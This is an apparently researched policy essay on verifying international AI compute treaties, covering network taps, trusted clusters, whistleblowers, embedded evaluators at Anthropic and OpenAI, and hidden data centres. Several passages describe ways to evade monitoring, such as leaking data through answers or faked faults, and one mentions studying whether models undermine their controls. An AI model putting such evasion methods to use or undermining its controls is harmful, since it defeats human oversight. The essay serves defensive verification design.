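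A data centre with 10,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak two million bits a second. If the operator controlled all the answers, it could leak the example developer's 100-billion-parameter model, which takes up 200 gigabytes, in a little over nine days. Making the calculation exactly repeatable would prevent this. Cankaya and colleagues point out that DeepSeek has published software that does so for its V4 model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

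Faked hardware faults would leak much less data. An operator could cut off an answer at a chosen word and blame a fault. With 200,000 chips and a normal fault rate, this would leak about 1,000 bits a day. Leaking the same model this way would take several million years, but the operator could easily send a short message such as a password.

The design would also need inspectors to make sure that no cable bypasses the gateway and that nobody sends signals by radio or through the power lines. The tap doesn't stop a secret computation inside the building, which a state might want to run even if only a few words of the results could leave. Taps on the cables between the chips could help, and Cankaya and colleagues say they are working on these.

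Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for a data centre that answers customers' questions, so its records would reveal less about training. In the earlier example of an incomplete record, the developer copied its last checkpoint to a second data centre and continued training there. A gateway at the first site would have recorded a transfer of about 1.2 terabytes, and the host would have had to open it or refuse to. But such transfers are routine when a company trains one model across several sites. In a discussion of Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a reader suggested requiring that whatever leaves one monitored site match what arrives at another. Cankaya replied that the links between sites would be hard to secure and carry too much data to capture in full, so verifiers might have to sample the data at random.

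A data centre that the verifying state doesn't know about has no gateway. One commenter on the overview objected that the scheme fails if a government and its companies can build such sites in secret, and that both sides need a way to track chips that they both trust. Cankaya agreed that this problem is very important but left it out of scope. The devices could make a known site's records much more believable, but states would still need the chip counts and satellites discussed earlier to find secret sites.

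### A computer that examines secrets

Once the verifying state challenges a hash, somebody has to inspect the data behind it. The data may include the developer's model and its customers' conversations, so the host won't hand it to a rival. Shavit proposed a *trusted cluster*, a set of computers that both sides accept as neutral and that can rerun parts of a training run.

In Cankaya's overview, the host sends the challenged data into a sealed facility. Computers inside hash it to confirm that it is the data the tap recorded, repeat the calculation, and check the result against the treaty's rules. They then release a short statement in a format agreed beforehand. The statement might give the number of operations in a segment of the declared run and whether the result matched the developer's checkpoint.

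The verifying state relies on this facility for accurate results, and the host relies on it to reveal nothing else. The overview claims that the two sides never have to trust the same digital component. Each side could run the same check on its own equipment inside the facility and compare the results, while taps controlled what left the building. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya proposes moving all the complicated checks into such a facility so that the taps could stay simple enough for inspectors to examine physically.

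The short format limits how much data the audits can leak. If every audit produced only "pass" or "fail", 3,200 audits would release 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. Even if the verifying state used every answer to steal data, it would get two billionths of the 200-gigabyte model. The greater danger to the host is that someone carries the data out of the building or finds a way to transmit it.

Cankaya thinks the need to avoid detection puts a cheating host at a disadvantage. If it wants to stay in the treaty, it has to defeat every layer of monitoring on every attempt, whereas a burglar who doesn't mind being seen can keep trying until something works. Cankaya acknowledges that the host can improve its chances by practising on a copy of the equipment.

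This argument is weaker if the equipment often gives false alarms. A commenter on the overview warned that a cheating host could hide its violations among them and wait for the verifying state to stop taking alarms seriously. Suppose that the facility runs 3,200 audits a day and that one in 1,000 fails because of an ordinary fault, which gives about 96 failures a month. If the host falsifies another 0.1 per cent of its records, the number rises to about 192. A single failure wouldn't prove cheating, but this increase would be noticeable because chance alone would rarely move the monthly total by more than about 20. The verifying state would have to know the normal rate beforehand, from tests on equipment that the host couldn't make worse on purpose. The two governments would also need to agree on what happens after a failure, which Cankaya's draft doesn't yet specify.

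### What engineers have built

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the pilot combines network taps with a method that reruns a model's answers and allows for small rounding differences. The firm is also working on ways to wipe a computer's memory, which a trusted cluster would need between audits.

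The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. Amodo reports that this team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Such tests matter more than a working demonstration, because a treaty device has to withstand attacks by an opponent who owns the building where it is installed and has years to prepare.

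Amodo also keeps a status review of the field, which Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises. The methods for comparing an original calculation with its rerun have made significant progress. But the review grades almost everything else needed for a working system as not on track, including the security of the computers that do the rerunning, assurance that installers have fitted the taps correctly, and physical security. Nobody had yet begun testing the recomputation systems by attacking them. Both firms build this equipment, so they have little reason to exaggerate how much work remains.

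Participants at the May workshop came to a similar view. Many of the methods they discussed weren't ready for use at scale, though they thought recent advances were making them technically feasible. Proving which version of a model is running was the one application singled out in the account as both workable with current methods and commercially useful. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype. Proving how much computation went into training was still a topic for future research.

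The workshop's account concludes that signed reports from hardware inside an adversary's data centre are probably insufficient on their own against a powerful state, and that outside measurements are likely to resist some kinds of manipulation better. Power meters and similar sensors give less detail, so they also expose fewer secrets.

### The readiness gap

Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use and what kind of rule they would serve. Domestic regulation can rely mostly on tools that exist or nearly exist, such as cloud companies' billing records and identity checks on their customers. A treaty with a verification body would need meters on the chips, proofs of training, FlexHEG processors and off-switches, all of which Ansari rates as still needing research and development.

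Exceptions include physical inspection and power monitoring, which Ansari also rates highly for treaty use and which states could use now, at least for rough checks. These tools are best at finding chips and showing that they are in use. The gap between suitability for a treaty and readiness is widest for tools that would show what the chips computed, which is what a training record describes.

Ansari relies on an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop the mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work began now, the gap would close between about 2032 and 2034. Requiring such features in all of the most advanced chips is possible today because only a few companies can build them. Ansari thinks this concentration might last until about 2036, but might already be eroding by 2032. The ratings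 are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along.

Ansari's list doesn't include network taps, which their advocates propose because they avoid the four-year wait for new chips. Taps can be added to existing data centres. The goal in Cankaya's overview is to install them within weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware they monitor and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet finished such a system or tested one against a serious opponent.

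Others answer that governments should pay for the missing work before they need it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up verification technology for parties that distrust each other, though they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the harms. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American scientists used their own instruments to measure a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. A treaty limiting the size of such tests had been unratified since 1974, partly because the US government doubted that it could check Soviet compliance. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

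A treaty could also begin without the devices. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the data centres could reopen once verification tools were ready. On this view, an early agreement would be more expensive but still possible, and owners of idle chips would have a strong reason to help finish the equipment. People would still have to install the taps and guard the cables, and both governments would have to trust them.

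## The view that people and joint institutions must vouch for the records

Taps and meters need people to install and guard them, so some advocates would rely on people more directly. A developer can rewrite its logs in an afternoon, but the engineers, technicians, accountants and managers who worked on a large training run will remember what happened. A false record stays believable only while everyone who knows the truth keeps quiet.

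### How many people can keep a secret

Suppose that n people know a declaration is false, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of telling the verifying state in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent for the year is

0.99^n

This is 90 per cent for 10 insiders, 37 per cent for 100 and only 5 per cent for 300.

But insiders don't decide independently if a government has ordered the forgery, because it can threaten and watch all of them at once. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that this pressure works, cutting each person's chance of talking to 1 in 10,000, and a 40 per cent chance that it has no effect. For 300 insiders, the chance of silence is then

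0.6 × 0.9999^300 + 0.4 × 0.99^300 = 0.60

That is 60 per cent instead of 5, and even with 3,000 insiders it would be 44 per cent. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments got no senior defector from it until 1989.

The people who know about a lie may also be far fewer than those who worked on the run. In the earlier example, hundreds of engineers might know that the chips ran at 60 per cent utilisation, but perhaps only five people know that the ministry declared 40, so the rest have nothing to report. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring the host state to show each declaration to the staff who worked on the run, so that hundreds of people would recognise a false figure.

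### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on the AI workforce: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each of these three could expose a false statement about a declared run or reveal an undeclared data centre. They also need little preparation, unlike the chip-based and external devices.

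The whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations privately, in reports of narrow scope. The narrow scope might let an engineer report an undeclared run without revealing the model's design, which would give the host state less excuse to call the report espionage. Keeping reports private would help to hide who made them. Whistleblower protections could also let employees credibly confirm their employer's claims, according to the United Nations brief on verification. An engineer's confirmation has little credibility if the engineer would be punished for refusing to give it.

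A host state that ordered the forgery can't be relied on to protect the people who expose it. One remedy is to make contact with inspectors so routine that it identifies nobody. If inspectors privately interviewed 50 randomly chosen people each month from a staff of 500, they would meet about 360 different people in a year, and the host state couldn't tell from the list of meetings who had talked. It could still punish people at random, or send an official to sit in on the interviews.

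People may refuse to talk to inspectors because they fear their government, whether or not it is breaking the treaty. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad to do so. Two months later, Hans Blix reported that all 11 people whom inspectors had asked for interviews in Baghdad had insisted on speaking at Iraq's own monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present. Iraq no longer had any weapons stockpiles, but these refusals looked like evidence that it was hiding some.

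Interviews are better at exposing an invented history than one altered number. If a developer made up a whole training run, inspectors could separately ask four engineers which of five faults had stopped it for longest. If the engineers had to guess, the chance of all four giving the same answer would be only 1 in 125. But if the run was real and the developer changed only its utilisation, the engineers could memorise one false figure and describe everything else truthfully. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well interviews would work, because that depends on how well accomplices can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but the researchers warn that governments could abuse them.

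Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders or break into computers without the host state's agreement. The American think tank IFP recommends that US agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing. Baker and colleagues note that this approach is more adversarial than the others, that its results are harder for third parties to check, and that its effectiveness is unclear.

Whatever its source, a tip should change the verifying state's mind more than silence does. Suppose that 40 per cent of violations produce a tip within a year, as in the example with 300 insiders, and that 2 per cent of compliant states are falsely accused by someone with a grudge or something to sell. If the verifying state initially puts the chance of a violation at 10 per cent, a tip would raise that to 69 per cent (40 in 58), and a year without one would lower it to about 6 per cent (60 in 942).

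The verifying state can check what the informant says. If an engineer says that the developer continued training at a second data centre in March, inspectors can ask for that site's electricity bills and rerun the training segments from around that date. They can also hash a leaked log and compare the result with the developer's early commitment. A mismatch wouldn't show which log was false, but the host state would have to explain why there were two.

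### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve people, including researchers from China and the United States. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could achieve together on verification and where the limits lie. They then turn the aims of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims and discuss three approaches to checking them, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

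Suppose a developer claims that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Overseers would read the developer's logs and question its staff, a proof would show that the declared steps produced the declared model, and infrastructure such as taps and meters would record what the data centre did. Of these methods, oversight depends most on the judgement and loyalty of individuals. It also covers the widest range of questions, since an auditor can ask what a model is for or whether managers ignored a failed safety test, which a FLOP total would not show.

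Shih and colleagues treat the approaches as complementary and say the methods vary in maturity. They discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. They leave open which arrangements would be practical and acceptable to both sides, and say finding out will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

### A public account of chip-hours

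A week earlier, Dean and Larsen (2026) had proposed a detailed form of oversight for AI companies in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want to slow AI development by limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, while the share used to serve customers rises to 51 per cent.

Each company would keep a database of all the chip-hours it uses. Every entry would give the type of chip, the time and the user, and entries for research jobs would also list the code and datasets. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would identify it. The company would use AI and human reviewers to separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't, and would estimate how much of its hardware was idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen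 projects classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

Publication would increase the number of people who could spot a lie. An engineer who knew that one of the 30 projects was really capabilities research would see the false description. Dean and Larsen also expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully to avoid signing something false.

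Dean and Larsen think the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure is an estimate, not a result measured at a company.

The estimate also doesn't apply to a hostile government. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that punishes misreporting, starting with the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53 and moving to financial disclosures or stricter regulation. These channels all depend on a host state that wants the truth. Dean and Larsen warn that even then, executives might lie, staff might conspire without their leaders' knowledge, and companies might exploit loopholes such as using outside computing power. A related proposal, the AI Futures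 Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, recommends moving from domestic to international pacing if feasible, but acknowledges that the proposal's details would have to change.

An error of 6 per cent matters little if the aim is to cut capabilities research from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, but it would be too large for the earlier threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the error is a share of all chip-hours, it would come to 5.3 million chip-hours a year at a data centre with 10,000 chips, almost as many as the 5.6 million in the declared run. At a data centre with 100,000 chips, a year's error would be enough for seven secret runs at the threshold.

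### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some information about computing and training is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Its first embedded team comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the terms.

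OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team whose size is public. That team will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods used to control them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
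| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have | Models, data and records needed to assess four agreed claims |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with staff who aren't pre-approved |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

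OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Transluce will spend six weeks on the company's alignment tests but can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

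These evaluators study how models behave and how developers manage risk, and nobody has announced that they will certify the size of a training run. METR would probably struggle to do so at Anthropic without access to the model architecture, since it might be unable to count the parameters and use that count to check the run's size.

Critics say OpenAI has fallen short of its chief executive's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

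OpenAI's rule about conversations with staff would be a serious problem under a treaty. As thezvi reports, Apollo can't publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to attest. But without other evidence, Apollo can publish the employee's account only as a statement by the company, which removes much of the reason for asking employees.

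OpenAI's staff may also have become more cautious. The company fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the company said they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they could discourage others from talking to evaluators.

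### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

In a separate project that began before Anthropic embedded the METR team, METR studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

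This is good evidence that an evaluator can contradict the developer that invited it. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

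An American company has more reason to keep such details from a Chinese official than from most other readers. The official would receive METR's conclusions without the evidence, from an American organisation that an American company had chosen. An American official would have the same difficulty with a Chinese evaluator.

Evaluators chosen by one side mainly help against rogue developers. Suppose they caught every developer that cheated on its own, but no violation that the host government ordered or joined. If the rival believed that the government was behind 97.5 per cent of violations, as in the earlier example, a clean record would lower its suspicion only from 10 per cent to about 9.8 per cent. If it believed that the government was behind only half, its suspicion would fall to about 5 per cent, which is only slightly better than the 6 per cent reached earlier under the same assumption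 without evaluators.

### What a joint secretariat would need

The obvious remedy is to let each side send its own inspectors. Brazil and Argentina have done this since the early 1990s through a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Neither government has to trust inspectors the other chose. But the two countries had already begun opening their nuclear sites to each other in the 1980s, and the IAEA also inspects those sites.

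China has also accepted foreign inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that the IAEA works there alongside two Chinese nuclear bodies that belong to Party-led ministries. It suggests that this could be a useful precedent for AI, even though true regulatory independence is unrealistic in China. The precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, decides which facilities to offer for inspection. An AI secretariat would need to choose for itself which sites, records and staff to examine.

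It would also need independent sources of information. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the IAEA compares a state's reports with the findings of IAEA inspectors and with other material, such as news, scientific papers and information from other states. Krawec suggests that AI developers could likewise give a central body a confidential inventory of each data centre's hardware. She rates the feasibility of this as low for now, because it would require a body with the power to compel developers to report. A public database of open-source information about AI would be much easier, since researchers could build one without government permission.

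The secretariat's staff should work for it, not for the governments that nominated them. The UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on experts lent by governments, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The commission's successor made its inspectors UN employees. Employing inspectors directly wouldn't stop every spy, so an AI secretariat would probably examine models and training data inside a sealed facility like the trusted cluster described earlier.

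The two governments would also have to decide what happens when their inspectors disagree. The accused state could block any finding that needed approval from both sides, but letting either side issue findings alone would allow a state to make false accusations at little risk to itself. The secretariat could instead publish the measurements both teams accept, such as chip counts and hash comparisons, and let each team attach its own opinion. Each government would then decide for itself whether there had been a breach.

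Even a well-designed joint body can work only while both governments take part. New START had a commission in which American and Russian officials discussed problems with the treaty, but Russia called off its meeting in November 2022, three months before suspending participation in the treaty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the US-China talks on AI safety are already vulnerable to concerns about intent, access, verification and security.

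Some of the work could begin without a treaty. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Chinese scholar Dong calls on scientists from China, the United States and other countries to work out how independent checks could protect model parameters and trade secrets. A team of inspectors from China and the United States could practise on a small, harmless model after people outside the team had falsified some of its training records. The two governments would then learn how often their inspectors, working together, caught false records and how often they wrongly flagged genuine ones.

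## What divides these views: missing records, exposed secrets and acceptable doubt

Inspectors could catch every altered log and still miss a second model that nobody had told them about. Most people in this debate accept that a verifying state can check a signature or rerun a segment of training. They disagree about how much undeclared training matters, how much a state can safely reveal, and how much doubt a government should accept.

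### Runs that nobody declared

Baker and colleagues divide verification into tasks according to where a violation could occur. The verifying state has to check its rival's declared uses of computing, account for all other activity in the data centres it knows about, and make sure there are no hidden data centres.

| Place of the violation | Developer's own records that help | Other records that help |
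| --- | --- | --- |
| A declared run | Data, code, checkpoints and early commitments | Chip counts, electricity readings |
| Other work at a known site | Accounts of chip-hours, if they cover every job | Fingerprints of network traffic, electricity readings |
| A hidden site | None directly | Factory, sales and customs records; tips from staff and suppliers |

For known sites, the traffic fingerprints that Cankaya and colleagues propose would be raw evidence of whether the operator ran anything it hadn't declared.

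A host state's records can help reveal hidden sites only through what they leave out. If factories delivered a million chips to a country and its declarations list 960,000, the host state has to explain the other 40,000. A plain list of chips is therefore more useful here than the most detailed training log. Suppliers may also know about a hidden site, since even one with a small and loyal staff has to buy cooling equipment. The draft treaty text in If Anyone Builds It's *Article X* would protect suppliers as well as employees who report concealed chips or undeclared data centres.

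A government that plans to cheat will do so where its rival is least likely to notice. Suppose the verifying state would catch 90 per cent of violations in declared runs, 50 per cent elsewhere at known sites, and 20 per cent at hidden sites. If violators chose among these places at random, a search that found nothing would lower the suspected chance of a violation from 10 per cent to about 5. If they all used hidden sites, it would lower it only to about 8 per cent, and catching 99 per cent of violations in declared runs instead of 90 would make no difference. The checks on known sites would still be worth having, because without them a cheating government wouldn't need to build a hidden site.

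### How small a hidden run could be

The answer depends heavily on the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* lists treaty proposals that would ban training above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the speed and utilisation of the chips in the earlier example, a hidden site would need this long to reach each level:

| Hidden chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
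| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent if nobody tries to hide them, but their chances drop sharply below that size. If a state does try to hide its sites, outsiders can't rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. A cap of 10^27 FLOP might therefore be enforceable without much help from the rival, while a site of 1,000 chips could exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP in less than a year. The 10,000 figure comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

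Krueger claims that governments could locate more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips, far more than anyone has publicly located so far. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings housing only about 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a proper census would find many more. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further tracing of owners.

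A run can break a treaty without changing the balance of power between two states. If GPT-6 Astra's training took 100,000 such chips about five months, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would be about a fiftieth as large. The hidden chips would matter more if better methods let a small run produce a dangerous model, or if they were used for something other than training. Reasoning models, for instance, can solve harder problems when they use more computation on each answer, so a hidden site could gain new abilities from a model trained legally elsewhere.

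A verifying state could estimate how many sites it had missed by comparing two lists. If satellite analysts found 80 data centres, supplier records led to 60, and 48 were on both lists, then the analysts found 80 per cent of the sites in the supplier records. If they also found 80 per cent of all sites, there would be 100 in total. The two lists together contain 92, so eight would be on neither. This method works only if sites missing from one list are no more likely than others to be missing from the other, which is untrue of sites that a government is hiding. A better test would be for a friendly state to hide clusters of several sizes while another state's analysts looked for them.

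### Access that reassures and exposes

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, starts from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's 2019 explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state will limit its weapons only if it can see that its rival is doing the same, but the access this requires can also expose the rival's weaknesses to attack in a later crisis or war. Often, any access sufficient to verify compliance would compromise the rival's security too much.

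The difficulty is greatest when a state can't see enough from outside and when banned and permitted work share a building. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so a rival can count them without entering them. Fermenters look alike whatever they make, as the Soviet programme showed, and the factory around them may hold many trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

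Daley places AI computing between the two. A large data centre is easy to see, but its chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly the country can deploy chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a treaty that both sides want can fail. The treaty is worth 10 units to the host state, which will accept any access that does it less than 10 units of harm by exposing secrets. Its rival insists on at least a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation.

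| Access | Chance of catching a violation | Cost of exposed secrets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites and chip counts | 20% | 1 |
| Meters and network taps | 45% | 6 |
| Inspectors inside the developers | 75% | 20 |

None of these arrangements satisfies both governments. Trusted clusters and zero-knowledge proofs are attempts to create one that does. If adding a trusted cluster to the taps raised the chance of detection to 55 per cent and the cost to 8, both governments could sign an agreement.

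### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Daley's main addition to this argument is that progress in AI can undo such a bargain. In the example, if the rival's analysts got better at interpreting the same data, their chance of catching a violation might rise from 55 to 65 per cent. But they would also learn more of the host's secrets, and the harm to the host might rise from 8 to 12. The host would no longer sign, even though the monitoring had improved.

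Daley describes a feedback loop. The host state supplies less data because it fears what its rival can infer from it. The rival is then less sure that the host is complying, and officials and politicians who must approve the treaty cite that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive access, which makes the host more afraid of spying.

Even one figure a day can reveal a lot. If a data centre reported only its total chip-hours, a 23-day plateau would show how long a training run took, and short dips might show how often the hardware failed. After a few model releases, a rival could estimate how many weeks usually pass between the end of training and launch, and predict the next release. It could combine the figures with satellite images, hiring and scientific publications. It could also store the figures and reanalyse them years later with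 better AI, so the host state has to guess now what its records will eventually reveal.

The loop is theoretical, and nobody has measured how strong it would be. Research on language models gives some reason to take the leaks seriously. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret it has been given, its harmless answers carry some information about that secret.

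Such leaks would matter if AI systems did the inspecting. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could direct AI agents to search a company's data for possible violations, which would make inspections faster but also give those agents access to almost everything. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a narrower role for an AI auditor, which would read the private files inside a protected processor, answer true-or-false questions about them and sign the results, without releasing the files.

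One true-or-false answer reveals little, but with ten well-chosen questions ("Was utilisation above 50 per cent?", then, if not, "Above 25?") inspectors could work out a developer's utilisation to within a tenth of a percentage point. A treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them. The auditor would also depend on the kind of protected processor whose keys researchers extracted in the TEE.fail attack.

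Daley wants monitoring systems to have what he calls *filterability*, meaning that they separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work on "minimal disclosure", which demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks. He doesn't think this work shows that a whole treaty system could be filterable against a hostile state, whose intelligence agencies can combine the system's output with information from elsewhere.

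Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic that new tools could make AI governance credible without states or companies having to expose their secrets. An experiment could settle part of this disagreement. Two teams of analysts would try to predict a developer's next release, its hardware failures and the purpose of each site. Both would have public information, but only one would also have six months of compliance data from a real data centre. If that team did no better, the data would be fairly safe to share for now. Analysts in 2035 might still learn more from the same data, so the host state would also want the rival to delete old data, and some way to confirm that it had.

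### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty would have let each side inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. As Daley recounts, the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and they never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

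The negotiators could have calculated the chance that each number of inspections would include a secret test. If ten of 100 suspicious tremors in a year were secret tests, three random inspections would have a 27 per cent chance of including at least one, and seven would have a 53 per cent chance. Inspectors who chose the most suspicious tremors would do better. But neither government could calculate whether 27 per cent was enough, or whether the extra 26 points justified four more visits by foreigners who might be spies.

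Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. It was physically possible for a state to muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity, but nobody knew how practical this was, since that depended on the rock, the digging and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters emphasised the difficulties and what would happen to a state that was caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard of proof followed from the science.

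A training run spread over many small hidden sites could play the same part in a debate over an AI treaty. Such a run is a real possibility, and it also gives anyone who dislikes the treaty a permanent reason to call the treaty unverifiable. Some people will oppose a treaty however well the instruments work. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether.

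Daley proposes making the doubts more precise before political positions harden. Testers would agree on which cheating methods to try, disclose their funding, have others repeat their work and publish ranges of uncertainty. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, did something similar for nuclear tests, developing and trying out methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Its work took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

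### What chance of detection, and how soon

A modest chance of detection might be enough to deter cheating. In the earlier example of a state that could gain $50 billion from a secret run and lose $400 billion in trade, lying stops being profitable once the chance of exposure reaches 12.5 per cent, provided the penalty is certain to follow. If the rival would impose the penalty only 40 per cent of the time, the chance of exposure must reach about 31 per cent. But if the host state thinks a secret model would be worth more than $400 billion, even certain exposure won't deter it. Two experts could therefore agree on how well the monitoring works but disagree on whether it is adequate, because one of them expects a lead in AI to be decisive.

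The discovery also has to come in time. IAEA inspectors aim to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn it into a bomb in weeks. They allow a year for low-enriched uranium, which takes much more work to make into a bomb. For AI, the equivalent deadline is the end of the training run. After that, somebody can copy a 200-gigabyte model over a fast network link in under three minutes, and inspectors can't be sure of finding every copy.

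A system with a 90 per cent chance of discovering a secret run within a year may still discover it too late to stop it. If the chance is the same every day, the system has only a 17 per cent chance of discovering the run in its first 29 days, the time 10,000 chips would need to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the two governments need two weeks to respond, the chance of discovering the run in time to stop it before that point falls to 9 per cent. Later discovery could still justify a penalty, which may deter the next violation.

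Records that arrive while the chips are still running are therefore better for a timely response. If a developer hands over hashes of its checkpoints every half-hour, the hashes could prompt a question the same day. A full transcript delivered after the run can only help to establish what happened. Daley proposes continuous reporting during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections, so that a government can act before it has proof.

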